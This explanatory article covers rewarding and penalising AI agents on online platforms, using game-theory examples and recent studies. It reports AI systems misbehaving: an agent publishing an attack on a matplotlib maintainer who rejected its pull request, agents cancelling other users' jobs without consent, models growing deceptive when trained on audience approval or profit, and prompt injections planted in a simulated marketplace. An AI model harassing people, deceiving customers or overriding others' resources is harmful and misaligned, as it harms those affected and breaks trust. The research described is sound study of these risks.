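# Rewarding pro-social and penalising harmful behaviour among AI agents on online platforms

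## What does it mean to reward or penalise an AI agent on a platform?

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf. Most agents today run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, which a developer has connected to tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a code editor. An agent's owner is the person or organisation that deploys it and gives it instructions. Definitions of an agent differ between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, defines an agent as a system that works with little human oversight, breaks a broad goal such as "make money" into steps, changes things in the outside world, and copes with vague instructions and new tasks. Because an agent acts on the world, it can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm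 once a person follows it.

AI agents now interact with each other on several kinds of platforms. Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for agents, had about 185,000 active agents according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026). In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire one another and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar but smaller experiment with its own staff, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Agents acting for 69 employees struck 186 deals over real belongings, worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human stepped in once the bargaining had begun.

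Agents are also active on platforms built for people, such as shared code projects. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires every contribution to have a human behind it who can show that they understand it. The agent then wrote and published an attack on his character, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

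On any of these platforms, behaviour that benefits one agent or its owner can harm everyone else. Whether a platform can reward helpful behaviour and penalise harmful behaviour depends partly on incentives and partly on who controls the agent.

### Two agents and an unchecked claim

Suppose two agents post on the same forum and each uses the other's posts in its own work. If an agent checks a claim before posting it, its own payoff falls by 1 (for the computing time, say) and the other agent's rises by 2, because the other can rely on the claim. If neither checks, each gets a payoff of 1 from the exchange.

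| What the agents do | Agent A gets | Agent B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only A checks | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only B checks | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither checks | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, probably the best-known model in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. If B checks, A gets 2 by checking and 3 by skipping the check. If B skips, A gets 0 by checking and 1 by skipping. Skipping earns A 1 more either way, which makes it a "dominant action". The same is true for B, so both skip and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by checking. Skipping the check here is called "defecting", and doing it is called "cooperating". A social dilemma is any situation where each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

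Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. If one agent alone starts checking, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual checking is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by stopping, even if neither is malicious.

Language models can spot a selfish, dominant action and will take it when asked to look after their own interests. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents in social dilemmas, used these same payoffs with five models released in 2024 and 2025, and told each model to maximise its own points. With a single round and no further rules, the newer models defected almost every time, including those that answered without step-by-step reasoning. Only GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.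 The result is weaker evidence about an agent whose owner has asked for accuracy, but many owners will ask for something close to "get me the best result".

Most platforms have far more than two parties, so a better model for them is a public good, which everyone in a group can use whether or not they contributed to it. Wikipedia and open-source code are common digital examples. In the three-player game that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player holds 1 unit and can put it into a common pool. The pool grows by half and is shared equally among all three players, including any who did not contribute. Each unit therefore returns 0.5 to every player, so the giver loses 0.5 by contributing it. If all three contribute, each finishes with 1.5. If nobody does, each keeps 1. A player who free-rides by holding back while the other two contribute finishes with 2 and leaves them with 1 each. The incentive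 to contribute is weaker in larger groups. With a thousand players and the same growth rate, a contributor gets back 0.0015 of each unit, although everyone would still finish with 1.5 if everyone gave.

Volunteer reviewers' time is a shared resource with a similar weakness. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, outsiders propose changes to a project through "pull requests", which somebody has to read. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* notes that pull requests are easier to create than ever, but reviewing one still takes a human about as long as it always has. An agent that sends out fifty careless changes leaves almost all the work of sorting through them to others.

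### What an incentive does to the numbers

In the forum story, a penalty is an amount subtracted from an agent's payoff. Suppose the platform charges an agent 1.5 for every unchecked claim. Skipping the check then yields 1.5 if the other agent checks and −0.5 if it does not, while checking yields 2 and 0. Checking is now the dominant action, meaning it yields more whatever the other agent does. Any charge above 1 has this effect, and so does any payment above 1 for checking.

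That assumes the platform catches every skipped check. If it catches only one in four, an agent that considers its average outcome will weigh the charge at a quarter of its size, so the charge has to exceed 4. If the platform also wrongly charges agents for one in ten of the claims they did check, skipping a check raises the risk of being charged by only 15 percentage points, and the charge has to exceed about 6.7. Poor detection can thus make a much larger charge necessary, and honest agents will sometimes have to pay it.

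In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) model such charges and payments as a transfer added to each agent's payoff. Designers commonly also require the transfers to sum to zero on average, so that fines on some agents fund payments to others and the platform does not have to fund them itself.

In machine learning, a reward is a number that the developer computes and that training adjusts the model's internal settings to increase. An incentive, by contrast, is any gain or loss that a platform or another agent attaches to an action, whether or not anybody is training the agent. The charge of 1.5 is an incentive, and it becomes part of a reward only if someone feeds it back into training. A "payoff" means how well an outcome serves the agent's goal, which has a separate source. The agent need not feel anything for an outcome to have a payoff.

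### Who controls what

Three parties can shape an agent's behaviour. The company that makes the model controls its training. The owner controls the instructions, usually text given to the model before it acts. The platform's operator controls the rules on which actions an account can take and what follows from them.

The MJ Rathbun case shows how little these parties may know about one another's role. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, and AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account of what the owner told him. The owner had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent's instructions were in a plain-English file named SOUL.md, which called it a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole".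 GitHub provided the platform but had no role in the models or the file. The owner claimed to have supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words and not to have read the attack before it was published, but nobody can verify this. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed it and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent.

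Control over an AI agent is usually divided among several parties. Nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index depend on the GPT, Claude and Gemini families of models, but other companies often build the agent around the model, business customers may configure it further, and the websites where it acts have their own operators. A website's operator may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms or check that the agent follows them, so a platform can usually work only through its own rules.

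In its office market, Anthropic made the models, wrote their instructions from interviews with employees, and ran the venue, an unusual position that let it compare the effects of all three. For the same item, its stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once the analysts had allowed for the higher asking prices set by those agents' owners. The market was a friendly pilot among colleagues, and it measured bargaining rather than honesty or harm. The case of the agent MJ Rathbun suggests that instructions can matter, if Shambaugh is right that its file primed it to be combative.

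Tewolde and colleagues object that a platform relying on developers and owners to supply well-behaved agents would depend on the goodwill of every one of them. Their simulations add a reason to doubt that this goodwill would last. They modelled a population in which users drift towards whichever model earns the most. Without any added rules, the drift drove out GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and average payoffs fell from 7% to 2% of the distance between universal defection and universal cooperation. Owners who pay for checking lose ground to those who do not. In its call for research proposals, *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation accordingly rules out work that assumes control over how every agent is designed or trained, and asks for methods that work when each agent pursues its own interests.

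A platform's rules have the advantage of applying to every account, whatever model runs behind it. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announces a setting that lets a project cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at once. Someone who reaches the cap must close one or get it merged before opening another, and maintainers can exempt contributors they trust. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes a stricter option that lets a project accept pull requests only from its collaborators, or from nobody.

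Neither rule requires GitHub to know whether an account belongs to a person or a program. That helps, because AI agents are often hard to identify. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically so that a website could confirm where they came from. A policy like matplotlib's, which depends on whether there is a human in the loop, is much harder to enforce.

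### What a penalty can change

Learning is often the least likely effect of penalising an AI agent in use on a platform. The model's internal settings normally stay fixed between rounds of training, so a fine or a downvote doesn't change them unless the developer later trains on it. Mostly, only the agent's notes carry over from day to day. MJ Rathbun's file contained the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and included an instruction to treat its files as its memory and update them. A penalty can affect later sessions if it is recorded in such notes, but otherwise it may leave no trace. The owner can also learn from a penalty and rewrite the instructions or change models, though in MJ Rathbun's case the correction after the backlash amounted to "you should act more professional".

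A penalty can also change an agent's choices immediately, without any learning. An agent that can read about the charge of 1.5 before it posts can take the charge into account. This works only if the agent receives the rule in a form it can use and the penalty affects the goal it is pursuing. For example, MJ Rathbun's owner had told it to fix bugs and to blog often about its work. A rejected pull request hinders the bug-fixing but arguably gives the agent something to blog about. The request, the attack and a later apology all fell within one 59-hour stretch of activity.

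Closing an agent's account stops its conduct on the platform whether or not the agent registers the ban, so a ban is more like recalling a faulty product than teaching a lesson. Shambaugh asked the owner of MJ Rathbun to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account went inactive. How long a removal lasts depends on how easily the owner can return under another name.

All of these are sanctions, meaning disadvantages that a platform or another party imposes after an agent has broken a rule. GitHub's cap, by contrast, is a form of prevention, because the software blocks the extra pull request before anyone has to read it or judge the sender's conduct.

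### A working definition of pro-social behaviour

Pro-social behaviour is conduct that benefits others in a group at some cost to the one who acts. Checking a claim, which has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, fits this definition, as does contributing to the common pool.

The definition leaves open who belongs to the group. When two sellers' agents refrain from undercutting each other, each gives up a quick sale for the other's benefit, but their customers pay higher prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn about such collusion in their own work on cooperation. The definition also leaves open who decides what counts as a benefit. MJ Rathbun's owner wanted the agent to repair scientific software for free, but the software's maintainers were already struggling to review a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents. Communities dispute questions like these, so the definition is provisional,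 and conduct on real platforms will test it.

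## What do agents do when a platform rewards popularity or sales?

Most platforms already reward conduct, though seldom for being pro-social. A social network shows popular posts to more people, and a marketplace pays whoever makes the sale. These incentives are easy to run because the platform only has to count likes or purchases. Charging for unchecked claims, as in the forum example, is harder because somebody has to find out which claims were unchecked. A reader can like a false post as much as a true one, so an agent that pursues likes or sales has a reason to be accurate only as far as its audience can tell the difference.

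### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an audience's approval to train models, making that approval a reward in the machine-learning sense rather than an incentive. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source in each case.

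Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts on them and picked one.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways, neither of which includes a term for accuracy. In "rejection fine-tuning", the model writes two messages from the same source and the audience votes. The losing message is discarded, and training makes the winning message, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, more probable. Formally, training minimises −log π(*m* | *a*), where π(*m* | *a*) is the probability that the model gives to the winning text *m* when shown the source *a*. The second method, "text feedback", also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters thought of the two messages, because comments might show which part of a pitch worked, while a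 vote alone does not.

Both methods usually made the models more persuasive. Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5% of head-to-head social media contests against its untrained version, where 50% is a tie. Llama with the same training won 54.9% of the election contests. In sales, Qwen barely improved under either method.

To measure harm, El and Zou had a larger model, GPT-4o, answer a yes-or-no question about each message. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

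| Task and harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
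| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The rate rose in nine of the ten rows. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. In the test set of 1,024, that is roughly 17 posts before training and 49 afterwards, so about 95% still passed. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its posts became slightly more popular, so approval and accuracy can also improve together.

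Some of the other relative increases rest on very few messages. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches to about 15. That version won only 50.1% of its contests, so the extra misrepresentation came with almost no gain. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from differently trained versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing.

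### What the harm checks could detect

The labels in the table are broader than the questions used to assign them. For disinformation, GPT-4o only had to decide whether a message contained a number or statistic missing from the source. One trained model wrote that a bombing in Quetta had killed 80 people when the article gave at least 78. The check catches this but misses false claims that contain no number. The populism check was for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which a candidate might use sincerely. The misrepresentation check is closer to a recognised harm, since El and Zou took its wording from US consumer protection law. It would cover the trained model's pitch for a watch case in "silicone", which the product description never mentioned.

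People who labelled 20 messages for each check mostly agreed with GPT-4o. GPT-4o did worst on unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten messages that people had marked as harmful.

El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to its 55.9% with the simulated audience. This is decent evidence that persuasiveness learned on simulated customers carries over to human ones, but the significance test treated every choice as independent even though each person made about two dozen. Participants chose what they would rather buy, so the test did not measure whether the harm also carries over.

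The harm also depended on who was in the audience. In a second run, El and Zou replaced the 20 characters with bare demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and whether the person lived in a city), and the models again learned to win. On average, populism rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, election disinformation did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. The models seem to have learned to appeal to the audience they were given, and whether that increased harm depended on the audience's tastes.

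### Later experiments, some with stronger models

Bargaining over a price gives a similar result. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding it for the profit it made when haggling with another agent. The model struck better deals and became less honest about its own price limit. When they trained buyer and seller together, the outcome favoured the seller and total gains fell below those of the untrained pair. Every completed deal in this game creates the same total gain, however it is split, so the lower total means that more negotiations ended without a deal.

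The same experiment suggests that some dishonesty arises without training and may not even benefit the agent. Five untrained models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, played games in which one side knew both price limits. The informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on an honesty scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness), where 1 means misleading but technically true. It still got the smaller share of the gains. However, concealing one's limit is ordinary haggling, and many owners would expect it of an agent that bargains for them.

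An agent can also become more deceptive without any change to its underlying model. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts from a simulated client. Each agent knew its own abilities and costs, but the client saw only what the bidders wrote. After one session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, much as MJ Rathbun could update its files. GPT-5 then won 48% of contracts, up from 6%, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%, although nobody had mentioned deception. Both measures also rose for the other five models.

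Before the agents revised anything, 84% to 94% of sessions already contained at least one falsehood, so the revision increased deception that was already common. The client also had no way to check a bid, which made lying unusually safe. When agents were asked to reflect with honesty as the goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract and deceived in only about 40% of its turns, but it made more separate false claims per session than when it reflected without guidance.

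The main contrary evidence comes from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which introduced a test called KnownLieBench. The model plays a customer-service agent. It first answers a neutral question, to confirm that it knows, for example, that the customer is owed a refund. Then it gets a business reason to deny the refund, but no instruction to lie. This separates lying from being wrong, which El and Zou's checks could not do. The commercial incentive affected capable models differently. Across 18 models, the share of conversations with a lie ranged from zero to 54%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied, Claude Opus 4.8 lied at most 1.6% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of conversations.

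A few small open models were also trained on KnownLieBench. Training that favoured the company's interests did not significantly increase lying, and training that favoured honesty reduced it. This seems to conflict with El and Zou's result, possibly because inventing a flattering detail is a smaller step than denying a fact the model has just stated correctly. Mild training pressure may therefore lead a model to do the first but not the second. Both projects used light training on small models, so neither shows what would happen to a leading model after months of commercial optimisation.

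### When the customer is an agent too

Whether deception is profitable depends on the customer, and on a platform for agents the customer may also be a language model. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The researchers wrote manipulative text into some of the business descriptions, so the experiment tests whether customers' agents fall for manipulation. It cannot show whether a seller's agent would fabricate a listing unprompted. According to *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), however, a recurring finding is that marketplace agents behave worse once honesty is no longer profitable.

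The manipulation took five forms. Three were familiar from advertising aimed at people: made-up awards, false claims of having many happy customers, and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. The other two were "prompt injections", text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent, such as a fake emergency notice that every competitor was under investigation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all five manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though the stronger prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments to the manipulator. The profit from a false award can therefore range from nothing to a great deal, depending on which models the buyers use. Fraud could become less profitable if buyers used more resistant models, even if the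 platform left its sales rewards unchanged.

However, wary customers do not necessarily make sellers honest. In KnownLieBench, simulated customers began with low, medium or high trust in the agent. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies succeeded against distrustful customers and 58% against trusting ones, but the rate of lying stayed near 38% in both cases.

Buyers' agents can also reward speed over quality, even when no seller is lying. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly preferred the first offer it received. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time, while third offers usually won almost none of the time, which gave speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. Sellers would therefore gain more from replying faster than from offering better food or a lower price. The agents did not learn from past sales, so the simulation shows the incentive but not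 how sellers would respond to it over time.

### One agent for each user

Agents can leave a group worse off even when nobody rewards them for likes or sales, because each one works for a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams where each user had a separate agent to teams where a single "coordinator" agent served everybody. They tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where users had to share something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking or food order, or the last slots before a software release.

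Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when the agents could message each other. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs, and each had an agent to run their jobs overnight. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

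Some of the behaviour looks like the defection that Tewolde and colleagues saw in games without added rules. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent around four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because an agent was at least setting priorities. This complicates the working definition of pro-social behaviour, since an action can raise the group's total while wronging one of its members.

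Much of the loss had little to do with selfishness. As budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, one user had a specific request, such as only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always received the request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not read it before ordering. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. A Claude model labelled these claims, and nobody checked its labels against human judgement.

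Agents honoured more requests when the platform's software blocked checkout until they had read every message sent to them. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that Opus 5 teams had previously got wrong, 73% honoured the request with this rule and 46% without it. A fine for ignoring other users would do little about messages an agent hasn't read. Letting only one lead agent check out made almost no difference, but adding a lead agent did help in the budget task, where teams of four or eight beat the coordinator once the lead was told to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, also above the coordinator's. Separate agents therefore don't always do worse, but each setting needed a different fix, and someone with authority over the shared space had to supply it.

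### Why a platform may keep a harmful reward

The platform's operator is the obvious party to change a reward for popularity, but it may be earning money from that reward. Suppose a platform makes 1 cent in advertising each time someone views a post. An accurate post gets 100 views and an embellished version gets 115, so the embellishment earns the platform an extra 15 cents. If readers who rely on the false detail lose 50 cents between them, the readers and the platform together are 35 cents worse off. Yet demoting the post would cost the platform its 15 cents, which is worthwhile only if the harm to readers also costs the platform enough, for example because readers leave, advertisers complain or a court imposes damages.

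Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. El and Zou similarly argue that when companies deploy persuasive models, the public usually suffers the harm from deception, while the company pays only if a court finds it liable. A marketplace that takes a cut of each sale has a similar conflict of interest, although it bears some of the loss if it has to refund cheated buyers.

There is less evidence on how large the conflict is in practice. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) modelled a question-and-answer forum that chooses which questions from an AI company to publish. They measured the forum's benefit by views, and the AI company's benefit by how uncertain its model was about a question. In data from Stack Exchange, a network of such forums, the most viewed questions were often not the most useful for improving the model. This supports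 the idea that engagement is a poor measure of other kinds of value. But usefulness to an AI company is different from harm to readers, and neither Fono and colleagues nor El and Zou measured a platform's revenue.

If the platform has little reason to restrain agents, someone else may have to, and the agents' owners are unlikely to do it. Each of El and Zou's training runs took only one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so almost any business could afford to do the same. A company that controls access to a model can refuse to allow such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the tasks that rewarded sales and likes.

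## Can agents be trained to value what happens to others?

When El and Zou trained models on votes, the reward depended on what an audience liked and didn't account for anyone the messages misled. A developer could instead include other parties' outcomes in the reward. Most designs for this come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number for each result, and gradually takes the higher-scoring actions more often. Researchers developed many of these designs on small neural networks in simple games before trying them on language models.

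Language models don't reliably value others' outcomes without such training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested them in repeated social dilemmas with a moral context and found that they often dropped a moral norm when following it earned them fewer points. Training on self-interest makes this worse. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, with a reward equal to their own points. All of them ended up close to the greedy outcome, including those that started out fairly cooperative.

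### Counting the other side's payoff

The simplest remedy is to reward every agent with the group's total:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

Here r₁ is what agent 1 earned, r₂ is what agent 2 earned, and so on. In the forum example, checking a claim raises the total by 1 whatever the other agent does, so an agent that learns from the total should learn to check claims.

Piche and colleagues tried this with a small Qwen model in a game called Trust-and-Split, where two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each agent holds a hidden rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The agents send each other one message and then say how many coins they want. If their claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Selfish agents both claimed everything and got five coins each, for an average of 27.5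 points per agent per round. Agents with the group reward left the coins to whoever valued them more and averaged 49.9 out of a possible 50.

In larger groups, the shared total is a poor measure of what any one agent did. An idle agent gets the same reward as a busy one, so training may teach it to stay idle. This "lazy agent" problem is one reason Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) looked for an alternative to group rewards in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*.

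A weighted sum keeps more of the agent's own result in view:

U_A = s·r_A + (1 − s)·r_B

The number s is the weight on agent A's own payoff. The agent is selfish at s = 1 and values both sides' payoffs equally at s = ½. Psychologists have a similar measure for people, called social value orientation, which describes how someone weighs their own welfare against the group's. *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Collins, 2025) describes simulated negotiations between agents with different orientations.

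An agent can remain fairly selfish and still cooperate. In the forum game, if B checks, A's weighted payoff is 2 for checking and 3s for skipping. If B skips, it is 3(1 − s) for checking and 1 for skipping. In both cases, checking gives A the higher payoff when s is below ⅔, and the two choices tie at ⅔. More generally, an agent should help if s times what it loses is less than (1 − s) times what the other gains.

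### Giving away part of the reward

The same arithmetic applies when agents hand over real earnings. In reward transfer, each agent commits in advance to keeping a share s of what it earns and giving the rest to the other agent. The table shows the forum game when both agents keep 60%.

| What the agents do | Agent A ends with | Agent B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Both check | 2 | 2 |
| Only A checks | 1.2 | 1.8 |
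| Only B checks | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Neither checks | 1 | 1 |

Checking is now the dominant action, because it yields 2 rather than 1.8 if the other agent checks and 1.2 rather than 1 if it doesn't. The transfers don't change the total, but they give each agent a stake in the other's success, so neither has to care about the other.

*Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) turns this threshold into a general measure of how severe a social dilemma is. The "general self-interest level" is the largest share for which every agent can keep at least that much of its own reward while transfers make cooperation dominant for everyone. For the forum game it is ⅔. The paper's example uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one side defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating then lowers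 an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so the level is ¾.

With more than two agents, the share of its reward that each agent can keep depends on who affects whom. Willis and colleagues compared two three-player games. When every player's reward depended on both of the others, each could keep only ⅗ of its reward. When each player's reward depended on just one other player, each could keep ¾, because it only had to give a stake to that player.

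Reward transfer looks much more promising for pairwise trades than for protecting a resource that a whole platform shares. In the three-player common pool described earlier, each player would have to keep less than half of its reward. With a thousand players and the same growth rate, each would have to keep less than 0.15%. Willis and colleagues likewise find that the share agents can keep tends to zero as a group grows if every agent's conduct affects all the others, but stays stable if agents mostly deal with a few neighbours.

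### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues' 2018 design penalises differences between payoffs. It adapts a model that economists had used to explain why people share and punish in laboratory games. For two agents, the reward is:

U_A = r_A − α·max(r_B − r_A, 0) − β·max(r_A − r_B, 0)

The α term lowers A's reward when A is behind, which crudely models envy. The β term lowers it when A is ahead, which crudely models guilt. In larger groups, the formula averages each term over all the other agents.

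In the forum game, guilt removes the temptation to exploit an agent that checks if β is above ⅓, because skipping then yields 3 − 3β, which is less than the 2 from checking. But if the other agent skips, checking yields −3α and skipping yields 1, so the agent skips too. Mutual checking and mutual skipping are therefore both equilibria. Compared with the weighted sum, this approach protects agents against exploitation but no longer guarantees cooperation.

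Hughes and colleagues tested the design with groups of five agents in two simple video games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so greedy picking can destroy a patch for good. Agents could also fine one another. Guilt worked best in Cleanup, if enough agents had it. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent improved the whole group's results by fining the others when they overpicked.

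The agents could see a running total of everyone's recent rewards, which an agent on a real platform usually can't. Collins's later work on "implicit responsibility" uses a narrower form of guilt that doesn't require a full comparison of rewards. An agent loses reward when it could have helped another with little loss to itself and didn't. In a foraging simulation, such agents learned to share with less training than ordinary ones. However, Collins had to write rules for that environment to define when an agent should have helped.

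### Influence and payment

Influence over others is another quantity that designers have rewarded. Collins cites a 2019 design by Natasha Jaques and colleagues that treats it as a motivation in its own right. In outline, the reward is:

U_A = r_A + λ·I_A

I_A measures how much A's action changed what others did, and λ sets how much that counts in A's reward. Such a reward can help agents coordinate, but it doesn't depend on whether the change benefits anyone. It could also reward harmful influence, such as the attack that the agent MJ Rathbun published, which strongly influenced its target.

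Language models can learn to influence others too. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), agents trained on full games such as Avalon, in which players have hidden roles, became particularly good at working out others' roles and predicting their decisions. They learned to steer votes when the reward explicitly counted that effect. Developers can therefore train agents to influence others for good or bad purposes, as with the persuasiveness that El and Zou trained.

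Agents can also learn to give each other rewards. Learning to Incentivize Others, a 2020 method by Jiachen Yang and colleagues, lets agent A transfer reward p to agent B, so that B receives r_B + p and A receives r_A − p. A chooses p by estimating how the transfer will change B's behaviour after B has learned from it. This differs from agreeing a price because A is influencing what B learns to do.

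An agent that accepts such payments can end up worse off. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) tested the method in a game where one agent must lose 1 by pulling a lever before the other can collect 1.1 at a door. Agents that learned independently stayed where they were and got 0. With payments, one agent learned to pull the lever, the other stopped paying, and the first kept pulling it at a loss. The game is a harsh test because cooperation creates a surplus of only 0.1, so a fair payment has to fall between 1 and 1.1.

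Chelărescu then let agents refuse payments. That prevented the exploitation, but neither agent settled on a fair payment and both went back to doing nothing. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, the payer lost out. The agent that collected apples paid so much for cleaning that it finished at about −60, while the cleaner made about 100. Each would have made about 5 without payments. These were small networks in toy games, but they suggest that agents can learn to pay each other without learning to pay fairly.

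### Moral rewards for language models

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used explicit moral rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, mainly against "tit-for-tat", a fixed strategy that copies the other side's previous move. The payoffs were the same as in Willis and colleagues' example.

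They compared several rewards:

| Reward | What the agent receives in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | its own points |
| Utilitarian | its own points plus the opponent's |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against an opponent that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Selfish and deontological | its own points, minus 3 for the same violation |

Utilitarians judge an action by the total good it produces, while deontologists judge it by whether it obeys a rule. The rule here forbids only defecting against a cooperator, so an agent may still retaliate against a defector.

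The model learned to defect under the selfish reward and to cooperate under the utilitarian one. Under the deontological reward, it almost never broke the rule. Tennant and colleagues also rewarded a model for its own points for 500 training steps, then switched to a moral reward for another 500. In later tests it behaved much like models trained only on moral rewards, so the effects of the selfish training were not permanent.

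The model's instruction in these games was to get the highest possible score for itself, so the moral rewards taught it to act against the literal instruction, at least in the situation it had trained on. That matters on a platform where owners may give similar instructions, though it also means their agents won't fully follow orders.

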